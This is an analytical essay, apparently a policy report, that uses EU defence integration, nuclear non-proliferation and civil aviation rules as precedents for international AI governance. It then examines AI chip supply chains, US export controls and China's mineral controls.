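Decisions on EU foreign and defence policy still generally require unanimity, so a single government can block them, and the EU's court has very little jurisdiction over them. However, member states have cooperated more on defence since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They used a joint fund created in 2021 to help pay for weapons that individual governments sent to Ukraine. In May 2025 they set up SAFE (Security Action for Europe), under which the European Commission can borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states, mainly for weapons that they buy jointly. They based SAFE on a treaty article about economic emergencies, which does not require unanimity.

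The European Defence Industry Programme has similarly industrial aims, which IAI's *The European Defence Industry Programme* (2026) lists as a competitive defence industry, products that arrive on time, and an efficient and resilient supply chain. A neofunctionalist can fairly count these schemes as spillover, since the Commission has used its economic powers to enter a field that governments once kept to themselves. But that step took nearly seventy years and a major war, and governments still own the weapons and command the troops. National spending is also much larger than spending under the EU schemes. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community* (2026), Germany's rearmament plan alone amounts to €900 billion, which is six times the limit on SAFE loans.

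ALCIDE's members would avoid the unanimity rule by reviving the 1952 treaty, which they argue could still enter into force if France and Italy ratified it. Italian legislators have introduced bills to ratify it. Schütze replies that the signatories abandoned the treaty when they formed the Western European Union and that much of it now conflicts with EU law. He also notes that it would tie European forces closely to NATO at a time when Europeans doubt the American commitment.

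### Why governments kept their armies

The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann gave the classic intergovernmentalist explanation in his 1966 essay *Obstinate or Obsolete?*. He argued that governments can accept a loss today on economic questions because they expect a gain tomorrow, but that no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss on questions of survival and national standing. On those questions, they prefer the risks of relying on themselves to those of depending on others. The French debate fits this well. The veteran politician Édouard Herriot told the Assembly that the Defence Community would mean "the end of France", according to *Final Vote*, a 1954 press report in the Papers Past archive.

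A domain can move across Hoffmann's line between high and low politics as technology and alliances change. Coal and steel were war materials in 1950, and currencies have long been symbols of sovereignty, yet governments put both under common institutions.

Andrew Moravcsik's liberal intergovernmentalism, set out most fully in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), explains integration in three stages. Domestic groups, above all producers, shape what each government wants. Governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Finally, they give powers to common institutions so that each can trust the others to keep their promises. In defence, producers have little reason to press for integration, because few companies would profit from a common army and many arms makers depend on national contracts. This helps to explain why the EU began with loans and procurement,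 which have obvious commercial beneficiaries. The theory explains the 1954 vote less well, because the deputies argued mainly about Germany, sovereignty and the French army.

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks put public identity at the centre of postfunctionalism, their 2009 theory. For decades, they argue, most voters paid little attention to European integration, so governments and interest groups could settle it among themselves. From the early 1990s, parties and referendums turned it into a dispute over who belongs to the political community and who should rule it. Voters may then block integration even when there are practical reasons for it. A common army is an extreme case, since citizens would have to fight under a shared command. The philosopher Raymond Aron called the quarrel over the European Defence Community France's greatest political debate since the Dreyfus affair, the scandal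 that had divided the country around 1900. Defence had therefore aroused this kind of opposition some forty years before the period Hooghe and Marks emphasise.

Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs think integration can extend to core state powers, meaning the army, police, taxation and administration. Their main finding is that the EU usually regulates how governments use these powers and seldom builds its own. For example, it limits national deficits but has only a small budget, and it can help governments buy compatible weapons without having an army. This arrangement is easier to agree on, but it can break down under pressure. In *Bellicist Integration*, they trace some of the EU's deepest crises to core state powers, beginning with the Defence Community.

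Craig Parsons, in *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003), gives more weight to ideas and chance. French leaders facing the same economic and military conditions disagreed, within parties as well as between them, about what kind of Europe they wanted. Leaders who won office for other reasons could then commit France to their own preference. The vote partly supports him, since Radicals, Socialists and independents all split. A more committed prime minister might have found 28 more votes. Even so, ratification would not have guaranteed a working army. The six had also ratified the coal and steel treaty, then ignored many of its rules.

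### Did Europe lack a military threat?

More recently, scholars have disputed what conditions would have allowed defence to be integrated. In *How Theories of State-building Explain the EU*, Kelemen and McNamara (2017) compared the Union with the formation of earlier states. Rulers had centralised power mainly to fight wars and to gain from larger markets, and the most complete states emerged where both motives were present. War made people readier to accept central taxes and armies. The EU grew mainly through markets and law. Although war shaped its founding, it did not have to fight one, and NATO took over its defence.

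In the published version of their argument, *State-building and the European Union*, McNamara and Kelemen (2021) conclude that market forces shaped the EU far more than immediate military threats did. They use this to explain gaps other than defence. The euro began without a common treasury, although states have historically created national currencies and taxes together, often in wartime. Free movement began long before the EU had any significant force to guard its outer border.

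The Soviet Union was nevertheless a very large threat. According to E-International Relations, Sebastian Rosato even treats it as the main reason for European integration. He argues that weak states combined against the only great power in Europe, and lost their reason to go further when it collapsed in 1991. The American guarantee is therefore the stronger part of Kelemen and McNamara's explanation. Joseph Parent reached a similar view in *Uniting States* (2011), which compares five unions. According to Social Europe's summary, he found that states form a lasting union when they fight a common enemy without a greater power's protection, whereas the United States protected Western Europe against the Soviet Union.

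Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made it possible to test part of this claim. *Bellicist integration?* (Genschel 2022) found almost no centralisation of core state powers in the first months. EU institutions instead helped national governments strengthen their own powers. Genschel argues that a military threat can block common institutions as well as encourage them. A frightened government may want more weapons quickly, and it already has its own army to build up.

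In *What drives contemporary political development?*, Freudlsperger and Schimmelfennig compare the war in Ukraine with non-military crises. The euro crisis and the pandemic led the EU to create rescue funds, banking supervision and large-scale joint borrowing. After the attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, the EU imposed sanctions but did not create its own forces, and Sweden and Finland responded to the 2022 attack by applying to join NATO. Freudlsperger and Schimmelfennig conclude that war is neither necessary nor sufficient for the EU's development.

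Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) objects to the historical comparison. Medieval rulers centralised power where strong states did not yet exist, whereas the EU formed among established states. Modern security also depends more on wide alliances than on taxing one territory to pay for a large army. She therefore thinks a lack of war does not explain the EU's limited powers, and that the EU has handled outside crises remarkably well without greater powers.

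These replies weaken the claim that a threat alone would have produced a European army. They do not settle whether American protection prevented one, because that protection was still in place in 2022 and Sweden and Finland chose to join it. The period since January 2025 is a better test, because the second Trump administration has openly questioned whether the guarantee is unconditional. So far Europeans have put most of their effort into national forces and closer cooperation between them. ECFR's *Making defence European again* (2026) calls for a flexible coalition, rooted in both NATO and the EU, that could act without America if necessary. Kelemen and McNamara could answer that building a state takes decades, but the early evidence favours Genschel and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni.

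### From six allies to AI

The six founders were neighbours, and the United States both protected them and pressed them to integrate. No outside power does this for the United States and China. France and Germany had been enemies, but by 1950 Germany was defeated, divided and partly occupied, and accepting joint control helped West Germany recover its sovereignty. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain anything comparable by opening its AI laboratories. Western Europe also did not integrate its economy with that of its main rival, the Soviet Union, so its history offers no example of trade leading military rivals to common rules on defence.

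Democratic allies come closer to the six states that founded the European Coal and Steel Community, but the United States, which protected those states, did not have to put its own steel industry under the Community's High Authority. An allied agreement on frontier AI would achieve little unless it covered American companies, which build many of the most capable models. The United States would therefore have to accept the rules itself as well as encourage others to adopt them.

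Such allies would probably find it easier to regulate national bodies than to replace them. They could require each country's AI institute to run equivalent tests, much as the EU sets rules for national budgets, and postpone or forgo a single international laboratory. Euratom suggests that they could also agree on detailed civilian rules while exempting military models. Those rules would still be useful, but the allies should not expect the exemption to disappear with time.

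Timing could matter as much as the choice of subject. The French vote against the Defence Community treaty came twenty-seven months after the signing, and the fear that had prompted the treaty faded during that time. A serious AI incident might likewise persuade governments to sign a demanding agreement that their parliaments later refuse to ratify. Negotiators could reduce this risk by preparing a text before an incident occurs, or by having the most urgent duties apply from the day of signature.

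Compute is the nearest modern equivalent of coal and steel, because control over chips and data centres affects both industry and military power. In 1950, however, West Germany had the strongest heavy industry and also most needed its neighbours' consent to become sovereign again. The governments that control the supply of advanced chips today are already sovereign, and joint control would require them to share their advantage.

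## Did the rules for nuclear power and aviation begin with economics or with security?

The European cases involved a few neighbouring allies, but nuclear energy and aviation were worldwide problems with both civilian and military uses, so rivals had to decide whether to accept common rules. Governments first tried to settle the military side of nuclear energy, failed, and started again with civilian benefits. In aviation, they agreed on civilian rules in 1944 and left military aircraft out.

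### The attempt to control atomic energy in 1946

In January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The United States was still the only country with the bomb. That March, American advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors could not police national atomic programmes, because the work needed for power stations and for bombs was largely the same. They proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. If inspectors found anyone else running such a plant, that alone would prove a violation.

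President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal based on this report, and Baruch made its terms tougher. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators that the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. The veto would stay, and each state would punish its own violators.

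The order of steps mattered because it determined which side would be exposed first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium supplies. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process. Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium reserves and the secrecy of their research, and that Washington was asking to see both first. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

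Inspection raised a similar problem. Visits thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) shows that Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, and Holloway doubts that Stalin expected or even wanted an agreement.

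Much of the public argument was about the veto, although it probably mattered least. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

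A better-designed plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and they warn against drawing too much from a single case.

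The Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence against starting with security when that means complete control of a decisive weapon that only one rival has. It is weaker evidence against starting with narrower security agreements. In 1963, without any economic bargain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They could largely verify this ban from outside each other's territory.

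### Civilian benefits in exchange for inspections

President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. Eisenhower proposed that governments, without having to disarm first, give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. From 1955 the United States also signed agreements with individual countries, offering research reactors, fuel and training.

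The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, with the Soviet Union among its founding members. Its job was to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that its help was not used for military purposes. These checks, called safeguards, combine records of nuclear material with inspections. At first they covered only the plants and materials that a supplier or recipient had placed under them, so a country could run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one. The IAEA's first detailed rules, in 1961, applied only to small reactors.

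The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this into a much larger bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 did not have to accept the same inspections, but they promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

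A neofunctionalist could count this as a success. The IAEA had spent eleven years building staff and methods, so the negotiators could give an existing body a bigger task. They could also offer civilian technology. But the pressure for a treaty came mainly from security concerns. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962. The following March, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

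The superpowers also had a selfish interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was especially afraid that West Germany would get access to them through a proposed NATO fleet. The two governments presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, only after Washington had dropped the fleet idea. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that the treaty worked because the major powers made it a pillar of their foreign policy. They offered protection to states that complied and threatened states that did not.

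Later crises led to tighter rules. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. This resembles Schmitter's build-up, since the IAEA gained authority without taking on new subjects. The inspectors never gained comparable access to the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.

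### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The help meant to win a country's cooperation may also bring it closer to a weapon, as India's test suggests. This is a serious objection to starting with economic benefits.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, describes American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. Suppliers wanted better relations with allies or favourable access to oil, and they underestimated what the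 recipients could do with the technology.

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found more reassuringly that countries that had power reactors or were building them were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Among states that already had a weapons programme, those with an energy programme were not significantly more likely to finish a bomb.

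Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks they also create political obstacles. A country with a power programme regularly buys equipment and fuel from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to see what it is doing. Its reactors usually come under safeguards. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because suppliers can cut off a programme it has spent heavily to build.

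The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which involved research and training, while Miller studied programmes to generate electricity. A research reactor can give a country useful skills without making its economy depend on foreign suppliers, but a fleet of power stations often brings both the skills and the dependence. Fuhrmann's result may also overstate the danger of civilian agreements, since a government that already wants a bomb may seek them out. So few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons that a moderate effect of power programmes could go undetected in Miller's statistics.

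Miller also doesn't think that trade restrains proliferation by itself. Officials worried about the spread of weapons from the beginning, so they attached inspections and the threat of sanctions to civilian programmes. Competition between suppliers can undo these safeguards, since an exporter that sets fewer conditions may win the contract. An economics-first order therefore depends on what suppliers demand at the first sale. India's reactor, for example, came with a promise of peaceful use but no international inspections, and India maintained that its 1974 explosion was peaceful.

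### Why aviation rules left out military aircraft

In aviation, too, some people wanted to start with security. Between the two world wars, when many feared that airliners could quickly become bombers, campaigners in Britain proposed giving the League of Nations control of the world's airlines and air forces. Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) traces these plans to national pride in British aviation as well as fear of bombing. In 1944 the governments planning the United Nations included an international air force in their proposals. The provision is still in the UN Charter, but nobody formed the force.

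Delegates from more than fifty states met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan civil aviation after the war. Many in Britain wanted a powerful international organisation that would protect British airlines from American competition, while the Americans favoured light regulation. The delegates could not agree on who might fly which routes or what airlines could charge, so they left most of this to later deals between pairs of countries. They did agree, in the Chicago Convention, on a system for common technical rules, because aircraft could hardly cross borders safely if each country used its own signals and pilot licences. Safety standards therefore came before trade rules, because common standards were useful to everyone and dividing the market was harder.

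The convention dates from 7 December 1944 and came into force on 4 April 1947, thirty days after the twenty-sixth state joined (United Nations, 1948). The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined only in 1970. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) limits the treaty to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include those used by military, customs and police services. State aircraft need permission to fly over another country, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

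The civil system combines harmonisation with mutual recognition. For example, Brazil certifies that an airliner registered there is fit to fly and licenses its crew. If the airliner flies to Kenya, Kenya has to accept those certificates and licences as long as Brazil's requirements meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention created. Countries may set stricter rules for their own aircraft, but a country that departs from an ICAO standard must tell the organisation so that others know.

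For decades ICAO had no regular way to find out whether governments applied its standards. In 1999 it began compulsory audits of national aviation authorities. The auditors examine a country's laws, its inspectors' training and how it licenses airlines, and ICAO publishes summary results. The auditors do not certify individual aircraft, and ICAO cannot ground an airline. Countries with attractive markets do most of the enforcing. The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992, and it refuses new services by airlines from countries that fail. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

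The convention still does not cover military aircraft after more than eighty years of this cooperation, though it does restrict armed forces in one respect. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, ICAO's members agreed on an amendment requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment did not come into force until 1998. Each government otherwise still decides how to build, test and operate its fighters.

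Civil aviation rules have also influenced military ones. European defence ministries have developed common airworthiness requirements that closely follow the EU's civil rules. Countries adopt these requirements voluntarily, and their own military authorities apply them. The common requirements help allies maintain and share similar aircraft without giving ICAO any authority over those aircraft.

The separation between civil and military aviation has lasted partly because the civil rules can work without covering military aircraft. Airliners are safe from military aircraft if military pilots keep away from them and controllers know where those pilots are, so foreign inspectors don't need to check military engines. A limited duty of care therefore left little pressure for functional spillover from civil to military rules.

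### Is non-proliferation the only strong precedent?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue more broadly, from the history of military technology, that only one kind of multilateral arrangement has a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. Under this arrangement, which they call "NPT+", a small group of states keeps the technology from spreading, its members agree on norms for using it, and the states that go without it receive economic benefits.

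The argument rests on a review of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, in which Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them. The ban also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The strongest states give up less under non-proliferation, because it preserves their advantage and does not require them to open their most secret laboratories to foreign inspectors.

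They think international rules modelled on civil aviation are very promising for civilian AI, with market access as the reward for meeting the standards. But they do not expect such rules to stop a military AI race, just as rules of this kind would not have controlled nuclear weapons.

This argument depends heavily on the condition about substitutes. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to allow inspections on each other's territory. This was a demanding agreement between rivals, but both kept other missiles that could reach many of the same targets. Precedent is also a limited guide to what states might accept in new circumstances, since the NPT had no close precedent in 1968.

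Emery-Xu and colleagues also do not claim that non-proliferation would be enough for AI. Non-proliferation tends to weaken over time, because excluded states resent the restrictions and companies want to sell to them. Major powers may also overlook violations by their friends. Export controls on strategic goods became looser after the Cold War, when the threat that had justified them faded. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly would be most feasible.

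The most important part of NPT+ for the dispute over sequencing may be its economic compensation. The NPT's negotiators put civilian benefits and security limits in the same treaty, rather than settling economics first and waiting for cooperation on security to follow. States had to accept the limits to get the full civilian benefits.

### Which features of AI resemble each case?

**The Baruch Plan.** Rivalry over the most advanced AI has much in common with the situation in 1946. A leading state would have to give up an advantage, and a state that is behind would have to show inspectors how far it has got. For some military AI, inspection may be even harder to accept. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, shells remain useful after inspectors count them, but a cyberweapon loses much of its value once an opponent knows about it. A comprehensive agreement between Washington and Beijing would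 therefore face the same disputes over what each side must reveal first. However, private companies build most frontier models, and governments can inspect and fine companies more easily than they can inspect another country's armed forces.

Advanced chips could play the part that reactors and nuclear fuel played in Atoms for Peace and the NPT, since Belfield would offer access to them as a reward for accepting oversight. The economic reward would be larger than it was in the 1950s, when the value of nuclear energy was mostly a hope, but countries would also suffer more if suppliers refused to sell. Chips bought for hospitals can also be used to train a dangerous model, and Fuhrmann found the same problem with civilian nuclear help. Suppliers could reduce the risk by offering access to a model over the internet while keeping its weights and the largest computers at home, but countries would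 then have to trust the supplier not to cut them off.

The exemption for states that already had the bomb is the most awkward part of the nuclear comparison. An AI treaty on the same lines would probably place the lightest duties on the United States and China. That might limit how many countries race, but not the risks the two leaders take. The superpowers were eventually able to agree to limit their nuclear arsenals partly because extra warheads added little once each side could survive an attack and strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing a military advantage.

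Commercial AI looks more like aviation than nuclear power, because developers sell across borders and governments with large markets can refuse products that fail their tests. But a military exemption like aviation's would be harder to contain in AI, because an army and a hospital may use the same model. A fighter jet is a different machine from an airliner, and nobody can copy it over the internet.

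## Is compute an area of shared economic interest?

Governments can control compute more easily than the models that run on it, because chips are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A seller can refuse a particular customer, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. The best chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few companies can make them.

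These features make compute a practical place to begin, but states may still want different rules for it. A government can use a register of data centres to plan its electricity grid or to hold back a rival.

### Who controls the supply chain

No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips alone. The table follows the steps in MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* and adds raw materials, memory and data centres.

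| Step | Main suppliers or owners | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China | Supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024 |
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Cadence and Synopsys (US); Arm (Britain) | About 5% of the market |
| Machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines; Applied Materials (US) | Cannot buy ASML's best machines |
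| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% | SMIC makes less advanced chips, with many more defects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | CXMT has begun small-scale production |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US), with about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | Chinese companies own just over 5% |

The research group Epoch AI tracks three critical components: advanced wafers, the packaging that joins chips to their memory, and the memory itself. TSMC supplies the first two, so both the United States and China would suffer if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, however, that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States.

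Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The gap is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter citing Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the American share of new supply at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.) That total is about a sixth of the 17.1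 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts worldwide, but the fraction is rough because the two estimates use different methods.

### What sellers and buyers have in common

Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute and has an interest in open markets. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Countries that host data centres also have a lot to lose. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* (2026) reports that Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and the region's data centres rely heavily on American processors.

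The United States also depends on trade in AI hardware. AI-related goods rose from 15% of its imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. The US government raised tariffs on most imports in 2025 but exempted many AI-related goods, so their effective tariff rate was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for all other imports.

Companies would also benefit from rules that last. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In November 2026, the day after Washington announced its latest controls, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20%. An investor who expects a building to earn money for fifteen years can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that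 changes every few months.

The commercial pressure for a deal with China is weaker than the size of the market suggests. Licensed sales to China of Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia can find other customers. Haas expected companies that profit from common rules to campaign for more of them, but Nvidia has campaigned for fewer American restrictions, which would not require China and the United States to agree on any rule.

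### Why the same chips divide governments

Both sides normally gain from a sale, but rivals also care about who gains more, because the one that gains more may use its advantage against the other. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. The problem is severe for compute because compute has military uses.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, bases his case for selling chips to China partly on relative gains. In remarks to Congress in December 2026, he argued that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry and weaken American leadership, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also thinks sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks sales would strengthen China's chip industry and that the United States should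 not make them. Both have commercial interests here, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

They disagree about which policy would better preserve the American lead. Neither argument gives China much reason to regard the chip trade as a joint project. If Washington benefits because Chinese companies become dependent, that dependence is a disadvantage for Beijing.

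### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the controls and extended them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. BIS said it was concerned about chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues concurrent rules* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024) explains that BIS's aims by then included delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

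President Biden's administration went further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Each remaining country got a default allocation of 790 million points of "total processing performance", according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the allocation equalled roughly 50,000 H100s.

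A government could get up to twice its allocation by making security commitments that satisfied Washington. This would have tested whether access to compute can persuade states to accept common safeguards. But in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration then loosened controls on China. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and chips that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. The US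 government therefore both restricted the sales and earned money from them.

BIS approved 879,000 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having military backing. It is unclear how many of the approved chips were shipped. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason.

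Chinese companies had meanwhile got around the restrictions on buying the most advanced chips by renting them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Before the latest controls, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected such rentals to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

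A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked sites. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

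Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists further licence requirements for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. However, Chinese companies may still rent compute inside the United States, and the data-centre rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

The rule also shows why companies complain about unpredictability. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls covered some of these arrangements all along, and invites companies that interpreted the controls differently to report themselves.

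### China's minerals and its own chips

China controls materials that chipmakers and arms makers need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). In December 2024, just after the new American limits on memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it extended its controls to seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

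That October, China announced a much wider rule covering foreign technology if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). The United States had long used a similar method to control foreign goods that contain American technology. Trump responded to China's rule by threatening a 100% tariff, but then reached a truce with President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

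Under the truce, China suspended its October controls for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended sanctions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they owned at least half. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025) gives the terms. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a broader, unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals.

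The November rule strained this bargain, and on 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still requires licences for these materials and forbids sales to the American military.

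Beijing is also trying to do without American chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips. About 600,000 of the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell were held up in Hong Kong because China had not let them in.

China cannot yet replace these chips. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

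The controls have so far kept China's output small, which supports Amodei in his argument with Huang. Yet Beijing limits purchases even of chips that Washington permits, such as the H200, so it seems determined to build its own industry under either policy rather than simply buy the best chips at the lowest price. That also weakens Huang's hope of keeping China dependent.

### How dependence can become a weapon

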